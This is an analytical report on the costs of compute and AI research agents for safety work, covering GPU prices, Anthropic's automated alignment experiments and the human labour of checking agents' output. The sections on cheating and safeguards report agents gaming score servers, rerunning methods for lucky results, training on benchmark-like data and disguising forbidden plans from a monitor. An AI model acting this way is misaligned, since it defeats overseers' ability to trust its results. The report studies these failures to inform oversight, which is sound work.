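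An H100 may work for six years or more, but its value depends on what else researchers can rent. The newest chips have become more expensive as demand for them has grown. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median listed price for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Each month's median covers the chips and providers listed at the time, so some of the change comes from shifts in that mix.

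Other recent data suggest that GPUs keep their value for longer than accountants assume. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rental prices were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if each chip had lost a sixth of its value every year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The six-year column in the table may therefore be more realistic than it looks. But the comparison comes from a year of strong demand, and a buyer needs the chips to hold their value through weak years too. Old chips can also stay useful to safety researchers after commercial customers have switched to newer ones, because many experiments use small models. CAIS was still running its cluster on A100s five years after NVIDIA released them.

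The two engineers in the example keep the machines running, but a shared cluster also needs staff to support its users. At CAIS, these staff answer questions, decide on requests for extra storage and review projects three times a year. Two support staff at $250,000 each would add about $0.22 to the cost of each available GPU-hour on a 256-GPU cluster. A charity that rents GPUs for many groups would need most of this support too, so this cost hardly affects the choice between owning and renting.

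WEKA's account of the CAIS cluster describes the problems that such staff deal with. The original storage system could not keep up with the number of files that training jobs had to look up, and about 30 researchers at a time were enough to cause delays. Users kept separate copies of the same data, and one user unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes. CAIS changed the storage system and set quotas, now 500 gigabytes per user by default, and it says its storage costs fell by 90%. The number of users later rose to about 200. WEKA has an interest in crediting its own product, but the problems it describes would occur on any busy cluster, and buying more GPUs would not have solved them.

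Demand for GPUs also peaks before conference deadlines, when CAIS users may be unable to reserve them in advance and have to rely on the queue. A cluster large enough to avoid queues in those weeks would be partly idle for the rest of the year.

Suppose a set of groups needs 200 GPUs for nine months of the year and 500 for the other three. If they own 500, utilisation is 55% and the cost is about $7.4 million a year at $1.70 per available GPU-hour. Renting everything at $2.74 per GPU-hour costs about $6.6 million. Owning 200 and renting 300 for the busy months costs about $4.8 million. This assumes that the groups can keep 200 GPUs fully busy and find 300 more to rent at short notice. A donor probably does best to buy or reserve only what researchers need all year and rent the rest.

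### Owned chips as protection against rising prices

Buying GPUs fixes most of the cost of compute for several years. If rental prices rise, the charity in the example above still pays $1.70 per available hour, while renters pay more. This protection is the strongest financial argument for a charity like Just Compute, which would buy its own hardware. The protection's value depends heavily on when the charity buys.

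H100 rents reached $8 an hour in early 2024, during a severe chip shortage, and fell below $2 in late 2025, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times article. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports a smaller fall in an index from the data company Silicon Data, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. By October 2026 Silicon Data's figure was $2.77. A charity that bought chips in September 2024 as a bet on rising rents would have seen rents fall by about 9% by October 2026, while one that bought in June 2025 would have seen them rise by 17%.

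GPU rents have moved quickly in 2026. Early in the year, rents for the H100 and its successor, the B200, fell to about 23% below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the Andreessen Horowitz data. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, found that the B200's price then rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents that spring and attributed it to a surge in demand for AI models and coding tools. By October, H100 rents were up 35% since January according to Asianet Newsable and 54% according to the Russian report, although both cite the same data.

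The B200 figures differ even more. Silicon Data put the price at $5.86 in October, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an "implied" price of $9.52 in late November. Prices may have risen in between, but the two measures probably also cover different kinds of rental.

Owning a cluster also protects a charity only from rises in the rent of the chips it has bought. If researchers later need B200s, a cluster of H100s does not protect them from a rise in B200 rents. Unlike oil, computing time cannot be stored. As 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, an hour loses its value if nobody uses it. A half-empty cluster therefore protects its owner only for the hours that researchers use, unless the owner can rent out the rest.

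A charity could instead use futures, contracts whose value changes with the price of something else. Suppose it plans to rent 1 million H100-hours next year and buys futures on them at $2.75 an hour. If the price rises to $4, it pays $1.25 million more in rent than planned but gains $1.25 million on the futures. If the price falls to $2, it saves $750,000 on rent and loses $750,000 on the futures. Either way it pays about $2.75 million, without having to own or maintain chips.

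Compute Desk (2026), which compiles GPU price indexes, announced the first of these contracts on an EU-regulated trading venue on 3 December 2026. They cover the H100, B200 and two related chips, and only approved professional traders can buy the contracts. The US exchange operator CME had planned to start trading its own on 5 October, but Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reported in November that regulators had not yet approved them. Two investors told Newcomer they had decided against backing companies in this market, partly because the compute shortage might be temporary. A temporary shortage would also weaken the case for buying chips as protection.

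Holding AI shares also gives donors only imperfect protection against rising GPU rents, because share prices and rents do not always move together. In October, NVIDIA's shares fell by 7.6% while rents were rising, and shares in some companies that rent out GPUs were among the hardest hit. Shares and futures also pay out in money, which does not always buy GPU time in a shortage, so owned chips have an advantage over both.

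## What AI agents have done in safety research, and at what price

To judge the price of an agent-hour, a donor needs some idea of what an agent achieves in one. The best evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026. In both, Claude agents did safety research with little human help and got better scores than human researchers, at a stated cost of $22 and $4 an hour respectively. Both experiments used outcome-gradable tasks, which a computer can score automatically by an agreed measure. Agents got much worse results when independent researchers gave them open-ended questions.

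### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems much more capable than they are. Researchers can study a version of this problem today by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. If the strong model just copies the labels, it learns the mistakes too. Researchers look for training methods that get the strong model to use the abilities it already has despite the poor labels.

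The usual measure of success is "performance gap recovered" (PGR), which EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, writes as:

PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

"Student" is the strong model's test score after training on the weak labels, "weak" is the teacher's score, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 65%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap, for a PGR of 0.25. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

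In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had about half a billion weights and the student about 4 billion, so a training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the models had to predict which chatbot replies people preferred. Each agent worked in its own isolated workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR score.

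Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of inference and GPU time, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents do not seem to have been much cheaper than the people. Anthropic's August experiment paid human researchers $150 an hour, and at that rate 14 eight-hour days cost $16,800. The agents did far more with a similar sum, but the two authors were limited to adjusting existing methods, and their score may have been easy to beat. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the examples its teacher was most confident about, then on everything at a slower rate. The authors' four methods had included a simpler version of the same idea.

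The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues accept that this made their test set more like a validation set, the data researchers use to tune a method. Some agents cheated, and the team disqualified those entries. It is fairer to test the methods on data the agents had not tuned them against. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a new maths task and 0.47 on a new coding task, which was still twice the human baseline. Another strong method scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse.

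The team's only test on a commercial model failed. They tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the score on a held-out test by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say the method tested was a different one, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. If they are right, nobody has reported testing the best method at production scale. They suspect, perhaps correctly, that they did not get a clear enough signal from the larger model, because they tried only one simple way of eliciting its preference between replies.

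A little human guidance made a large difference. The team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of each training example. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under 0.7. A fixed workflow for planning, coding and testing also made the results worse.

### Ten measured failures

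The August experiment was broader and had better checks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks (standard tests) already measure, including sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), deception, jailbreaks (disguised requests that get past a model's safety training) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page). For each behaviour, the team picked a small open-weight model, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, that behaved badly enough to leave room for improvement.

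Each run began with four agents writing a survey of published methods. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They described each method they proposed in a short paper before seeing its results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and a separate program tested the outcome. All five agents could see the scores and copy each other's code. They were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

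A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43% overall, while one that closed 80% on two and nothing on the third would score zero. The agents therefore needed methods that improved results on every benchmark. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

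The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also behaved better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. These results are better evidence than the April scores, because the agents could not tune their methods to the unseen benchmark. But the results depended on people choosing a varied set of tests, and when agents optimised for a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

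For all ten failures, the methods also lowered the models' scores on a test of following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The team's check let these methods through because, with only 200 test prompts, it could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A company would probably hesitate to make its model safer if doing so made it that much worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which matters most to someone worried about a sharp left turn.

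A smaller trial came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is much more encouraging than April's failure with Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 was optimising its Petri score, and the comparison covers only the ten chosen failures.

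### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored the same way as the agents' methods.

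The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six researchers who worked on it averaged 20%. However, Anthropic reports that Claude's best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. One of those six researchers therefore came much closer to the agents than the group did on average.

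The conditions strongly favoured the agents. The researchers could not see a score, change their method and try again, which was most of what the agents did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high, whereas a researcher's single submission has no such bias. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points above the true value.

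Chen and colleagues therefore see this as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would then refine what the agents find.

Thirty runs that each began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents that chose their own direction had also read plenty of human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used a technique that people had published. In a single trial, also on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Agents like these could get much less done in an area where people have published little.

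Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour. They paid human researchers $150 an hour, and one human idea cost up to $1,200. The $4 covers only API inference, whereas April's $22 also covers GPU time. If five agents ran for the full 48 hours, they would use 240 agent-hours and $960 of inference. Training and testing 150 methods would add up to 150 GPU-hours, or $600 at an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour. The total would be $1,560, or about $6.50 per agent-hour, excluding the cost of the models that monitor and grade the work.

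Agents are cheap on this kind of problem. They needed at most 32 agent-hours to beat the best human idea (five agents for 6.4 hours), which would cost about $210 at $6.50 an hour. The researchers together spent up to 34 hours on each failure. By this rough measure, an agent-hour achieved about as much as a researcher-hour, but the task suited agents very well and the researchers got no feedback.

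### Open-ended questions

Much safety research has no agreed way to score results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question of a strong research paper that was not yet public, so it could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper had spent months on the question, and they graded the agent's result as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference.

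They did this with two papers. One, by researchers including staff at the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether people can break a model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. This matters for safety because a model's personality affects how it behaves in new situations. The other is about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed.

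The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did well in the August experiment. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits, extra GPU credits and full web access. It could hand work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewing tools.

The graders gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other paper 1, a strong reject. One of them, David Africa, called the experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents settled too early on weak approaches. The agent studying personality planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial data, dropped them when the results were poor, and wrote papers about what did not work.

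AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The two agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started again, although both had time and money left.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Most of the 12 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents also produced some minor findings that interested the original authors, including that training a model to write in a misaligned style did not make it misbehave more broadly.

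A shortage of money did not cause these failures, since one agent spent just over a third of its API budget and the other about 40%. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found a better dataset than Claude had but made many of the same mistakes, including running experiments too small to give conclusive results.

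Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the team had also argued publicly that runaway AI progress is unlikely any time soon, a possible bias that they disclose. The team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and better supporting software.

Even so, the results differed strikingly from those of the August experiment, which used the same underlying model. The software around the model differed, but the biggest difference was probably the feedback. In August, an agent learned within hours whether a change had worked and could try something else. The agents in this study had only reviewers' comments and had to judge which criticism mattered most. If that explanation is right, more compute would help such agents little with open-ended questions until they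 or somebody else can tell good work from bad.

### Newer studies

More recent results are mostly consistent with this. *RSI-Forge* (2026) turned published research papers into 120 automatically scored tasks. In 68 of them, at least one AI model beat the researchers' reproduction of the original result within three sessions. The three stronger models made most of their gains in the first session. If safety tasks follow the same pattern, the curves that Hobbhahn wants funders to watch may flatten early, though a session in these tests is much shorter than a $100 million programme.

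*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct research agents that are creating new benchmarks, and found that people are still central, especially in coming up with ideas. This matters for safety work because both Anthropic experiments relied on someone having already built a good test. Agents that still need people to build good tests cannot supply their own scored problems.

Agents also sometimes stop before finishing. In early trials for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a set of open scientific problems, they often ended a session without submitting complete work. Researchers get around this by repeatedly restarting an agent and telling it to improve what it has. This is easy to automate, but someone has to decide when the agent has finished.

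Other researchers are building on Anthropic's experiments without repeating them. *ReSI* (2026) builds on the idea of automated safety training and adds a fixed check that every change must pass before the system keeps it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reuses the April setup to study how agents persuade each other. Its agents receive stored scores because the study is not about their research results, so it does not test the original finding.

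Anthropic released the code for both experiments, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication of either. The company sells the inference that such agents use, which gives it a reason to want good results, but it was open about the failed production test. At $18,000, the April experiment would be cheap for a donor to repeat. The repeat would be more useful if it also gave a team of people the same unlimited access to scores and the freedom to invent methods.

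### What $100 million buys

At April's price of $22 an hour, $100 million buys about 4.5 million agent-hours. That is as many hours as about 2,300 full-time workers put in over a year, at about 2,000 hours each, and is twice what the world's estimated number of AI safety researchers would work. About 520 agents running day and night would use up the hours in a year.

The number of hours varies greatly with the price. The table shows how many hours the same sum buys at the rates from the different experiments. The figures for Kirgis and colleagues are estimates based on how much each agent spent and how long it ran.

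| Source of the price | Cost per hour | What it covers | Hours for $100 million | Work-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | $22 | Inference and GPUs | 4.5 million | 2,300 |
| Anthropic, August | $4 | Inference only | 25 million | 12,500 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | About $8 | Inference only | 12.5 million | 6,250 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | About $60 | Inference only | 1.7 million | 830 |
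| Human researchers in the August experiment | $150 | Pay | 0.67 million | 330 |

The GPT-5.6 Sol run cost about 15 times as much per hour as the August agents, and its paper was no more publishable than Claude's. An agent-hour measures elapsed time, so the amount of inference it includes can vary widely. An agent may call on several others or spend most of the hour waiting for a GPU. In the August experiment, five agents scored about 150 methods in up to 48 hours, so each method took up to about 1.6 agent-hours, of which training and testing could take up to an hour.

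The value of an agent's hour also depends on the work. An agent that costs $22 an hour pays for itself if each hour replaces about nine minutes of the time of a researcher who costs $150 an hour. The August agents did far better than that by the rough comparison above. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked for six days and did not answer the question. The researchers think more time would only have produced a longer paper with the same faults.

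Even on suitable tasks, there may not be enough useful work to fill extra hours. PGR cannot meaningfully exceed 1, because at 1 the student already matches a model trained on correct labels. The April agents had reached 0.97 after 800 hours, so ten times as many hours could have added only about 0.03 on that task. Some of the extra hours would also have gone to duplicated work, since copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. A team of 2,300 people would disagree more often and try a wider range of approaches.

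The $100 million would pay for more than 5,500 repeats of the April experiment, and the $3 million for the pipeline in Hobbhahn's first stage would pay for 167. To spend that much, a donor would need either a great many problems that agents can score automatically or a few on which more work keeps producing gains. One run on each of the ten failures in the August experiment would cost only about $16,000 by the estimate above. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing good measures. If so, funding people who build such measures would at first do more than funding additional agent-hours.

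The prices in the table leave out the cost of the people who choose the problems and check the results, and those people are hard to find. A junior researcher also learns a good deal in a year of work and may then be ready to supervise others, which the field badly needs. Agent-hours lack this benefit. The August agents began every attempt in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what they had already tried.

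## The human work of checking what agents produce

A donor who buys agent-hours gets code, scores and draft papers, and someone then has to decide which of them to believe. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), both at Purdue University, gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make progress. Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 possible papers in optimisation and physical science and 8 proposals for laboratory experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that each of these 53 items would take three working days to check, which comes to about 160 days for one person. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers, that is about $190,000 of labour. The agents' work would have cost a little over $15,000 at pay-per-use prices.

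The three days are a guess, and the pair have checked only part of the output, finding no major error in that part. But the estimate suggests that checking the output can cost more than ten times as much as producing it.

Checking was much quicker in Anthropic's April experiment, where Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. A server had already scored every method, so nobody had to judge from a written argument whether it worked. People had done much of their work beforehand, when they chose the data and the measure. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar change in other sciences, where people spend less time reading code and more time deciding what counts as correct.

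That preparation takes time too. Before Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark for the August experiment, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the answer key was right and the questions provoked the intended behaviour. With four to six benchmarks for each of the ten failures, there are 2,000 to 3,000 items to read. At an assumed two minutes each, this would take 67 to 100 hours, or about one human hour for every 24 to 36 agent-hours in the main runs. Reusing the benchmarks reduces the human time needed per agent-hour, but each new kind of failure needs its own set.

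### Cheating on scored tasks

Agents that can see a score will look for any way to raise it. On the maths task in April's weak-to-strong experiment, the models had to judge whether a proposed solution was right. The agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could label solutions without using the weak model. On the coding task, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of those models tended to be right. They also wrote tests and ran the code against them.

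Other tricks exploited the scoring system. An agent could learn a correct answer by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Agents also trained many copies of a model with different random seeds (the starting numbers that make each training run different), kept the copy that scored highest by chance, and used it to train the next one.

None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they changed the task to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

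In August, Chen and colleagues had AI models read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning. They found cheating in 39 (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In ten, an agent used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that approved proposals. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

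The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the figure may not predict well how a more determined agent would behave.

### What the safeguards miss

One of the August team's three main safeguards during the runs was the hidden test, a benchmark that the agents never saw. It protects against methods that only work on the visible tests, but it covers only what its designers thought of. Chen and colleagues chose each hidden benchmark to test the same form of a failure in a new setting. A model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies because a user told it to, and a hidden test of the first kind of lying would not detect the second. In April, some of the shortcuts on maths and coding even worked on harder, unseen problems because those problems contained the same patterns,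 so Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

A hidden test also becomes less useful each time someone uses it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues did this once, to pick which leading method to test further, so they relied on Petri's simulated conversations for the final check.

As another safeguard, a monitoring model had to approve each method's code, and a second monitor rejected code that did not match its description. But monitors can enforce only written rules, such as August's ban on training with benchmark data. The main monitor also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may overlook the same things they do.

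The agents wrote a short paper on each method before seeing its result, which stopped them from inventing a justification afterwards and gave people something readable to check. An agent could still resubmit the same method until it got a good result by chance. Reading all 1,601 papers at ten minutes each would take one person working full time almost seven weeks.

The most useful safeguard may be a person who foresees how a measure could go wrong. In a separate week-long run, 12 agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in GLM-4-32B, an open-weight model. The highest-scoring version reached 48, while the best one that passed every check reached about 22. The version that scored 48 had become more likely to refuse harmless requests, a problem Chen and colleagues had set up a check to catch. A funder who saw only the safety scores could have released the next of Hobbhahn's grants because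 of a model that scored higher partly by being less helpful.

### Errors that nobody notices

These safeguards all depend on having something to score. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examines what happens without a score. It argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

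They start from a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. Each step produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys that system, which then helps to assess its successor.

Producing such an estimate involves what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people tend to misjudge them in consistent ways. One example is deciding how much can be learned about a powerful model from a test on a small, safe one.

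Another task is combining evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing the problem in a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same theory, which has a 10% chance of being false, and all fail if it is, the chance that they all miss the problem is at least 10%. The overall assessment could therefore be badly overconfident even if every study is sound on its own terms.

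Developers train agents partly on human approval, so on tasks that people judge badly, training rewards mistakes that people don't notice. Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents may also rely on arguments that people can't follow, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Copies of one model share training and data, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. If agents later design the measures as well, a flaw in a measure will affect all the research that uses it.

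Science usually recovers from mistakes like these. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. But people might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after a developer had deployed a misaligned system, when it could be too late to recover.

Nobody seems to have tested this argument by measuring whether agents' errors in safety research are harder to spot than people's. The argument is strongest for the decision to deploy a very capable system. A donor paying for agents to improve a test for sycophancy faces a much smaller risk, because other researchers can find and correct mistakes later. The risk grows if developers use many such results in their own safety assessments.

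Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, and neither is ready. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over, but they could not tell whether it had without some way to judge the hard task. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier parts, as in debate between AI systems. Some parts would still need judgement, and nobody has a good method for combining the answers when their errors are related.

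### How many reviewers

The number of full-time reviewers needed is the number of agent-hours times the human hours spent checking each one, divided by the 2,000 hours in a working year. At April's price, $100 million buys 4.5 million agent-hours. Checking them would take about 23 people at one human hour per 100 agent-hours, or about 230 people at one per 10, which is a fifth of the estimated number of safety researchers in the world.

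Few sources measure the ratio of human checking to agent work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that software teams report how much code agents write subject to human approval, but these figures do not show how carefully people reviewed the code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in November. The human workdays include everything people did, so checking must have taken less than one human workday for every 5.7 agent workdays.

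Gusev and Bernal Neira's estimate implies much more checking. At $4 an hour, their $15,000 of usage would buy about 3,750 agent-hours. They expect review to take about 1,270 human hours, or about one human hour for every three agent-hours. The table applies these ratios to a $100 million budget.

| Agent-hours per human hour | Basis | Reviewers at $22 per agent-hour | Reviewers at $4 per agent-hour |
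|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Illustration | 23 | 125 |
| 10 | Illustration | 230 | 1,250 |
| 5.7 | All human work in OpenAI's research organisation | 400 | 2,200 |
| 3 | Gusev and Bernal Neira's estimate | 760 | 4,200 |

Cheaper agents make the shortage of reviewers worse, because the same money buys more work to check. At $150 an hour, 23 reviewers would cost about $7 million a year and 230 about $68 million. Hobbhahn's largest grant includes $8 million for staff and overhead. Even if all of that went to reviewers, they could spend only about one hour checking every 85 hours of agent work. That may be enough for tasks with a good automatic score, but not for others.

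Companies already check for misbehaviour much more thinly than this. Pistillo and colleagues, who work with Hobbhahn at Apollo Research, calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that AI monitors on its most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. People therefore read roughly one in every one to two million of the platform's transcripts. Apollo has a monitoring product, which gives it an interest in showing that present checks are weak, but the underlying numbers are Anthropic's. The numbers cover a search for dangerous behaviour, and staff may check the quality of the same work separately.

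### Agents as reviewers

Agents may be able to do most of the checking. Other agents caught every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in their agents' work, including some major ones, before a person looked. In one project, agents claimed to have proved results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later agent found that the program checking the proofs had accepted invalid steps. The agents repaired the program, withdrew the claim and eventually proved results for 203.

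Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding independent ones would, because models tend to miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent votes. If each judge misses an error 30% of the time, nine independent judges would all miss it about 0.002% of the time, while two would both miss it 9% of the time. Adding models from different companies, automatic proof checkers or people helps because they make different mistakes.

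It is also hard to know how good an AI reviewer is. The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used agreed with the human experts in rejecting both papers, but the sample contained no good paper, so the AI reviewers might have rejected anything. Adding some strong unpublished papers by people would be a cheap way to find out. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, one model often judges another at the review stage, and only one of nine highly autonomous systems had an outside check there.

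Human reviewers need testing too. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review agents' work at AI companies. They propose planting flaws in that work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise for research, in which one team hides errors in a set of papers and another tries to find them with agents' help. A donor could pay for such a test before buying millions of agent-hours, and the result would show which ratio in the table is closest to what the work needs.

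Sampling can also keep the work manageable. If experts check 300 randomly chosen results and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the results are wrong. At three days each, the checks take 900 working days, or three to four people for a year, whether the agents produced 10,000 results or a million. Gusev and Bernal Neira want fields to run such audits and repeat them whenever the models change. The method works only for errors that experts can recognise, so it does not resolve the concern raised by Bowkis and colleagues. A low average error rate also offers little protection if an important decision depends on a wrong result.

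### Which safety tasks a computer can score

The number of reviewers a programme needs depends mostly on the tasks it chooses. The table sorts common safety tasks from easiest to hardest to grade.

| Who can judge the result | Examples | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A computer, with an agreed test | Reducing sycophancy or jailbreaks; weak-to-strong training; catching attacks that researchers have planted | Build the tests, keep some hidden and look for side effects |
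| An AI judge, with written rules | Provoking bad behaviour in simulated conversations | Check a sample of the scores and whether the scenarios are realistic |
| An expert, with enough time | Explaining why a method works; designing a new experiment | Read the work and repeat parts of it |
| Experts, but not reliably | Predicting how a much more capable model will behave; combining many studies into one safety assessment | Make the judgement and find ways to test it |
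| Nobody, without taking a serious risk | Finding out whether a powerful model would cause harm if it had a real chance | Find a safer substitute for the real test |

The last row comes from *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that Charlie Griffin wrote for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can usually measure the result safely and try again. If safety researchers often can't do this, agents may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

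Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about the middle of the table. In his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that much experimental alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. Reviewing this work still takes time, so a donor can't assume a small staff will be enough.

Tasks can also move up the table when somebody builds a good test for them. New or rare failures have no benchmarks yet, and some problems may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test for it. Until such tests exist, Hobbhahn's plans for control and monitoring are much easier to check than his plans for conceptual research, where people would have to judge nearly every result.

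## What money can and cannot buy in access to closed models

Companies sell some kinds of access to their closed models to anyone, grant others only to testers they choose, and keep the rest for their own staff. Extra money buys more of the first kind but does little to open up the others. A donor can therefore pay for a good test of deception that nobody outside the company is allowed to run on the model that matters.

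### From answers to weights

The table lists eight kinds of access, roughly from least to most revealing. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model writes by choosing one token after another.

| Access | What the researcher gets | A safety experiment that needs it | Who can get it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | The model's answers | Counting how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong | Anyone who pays, in countries the company serves |
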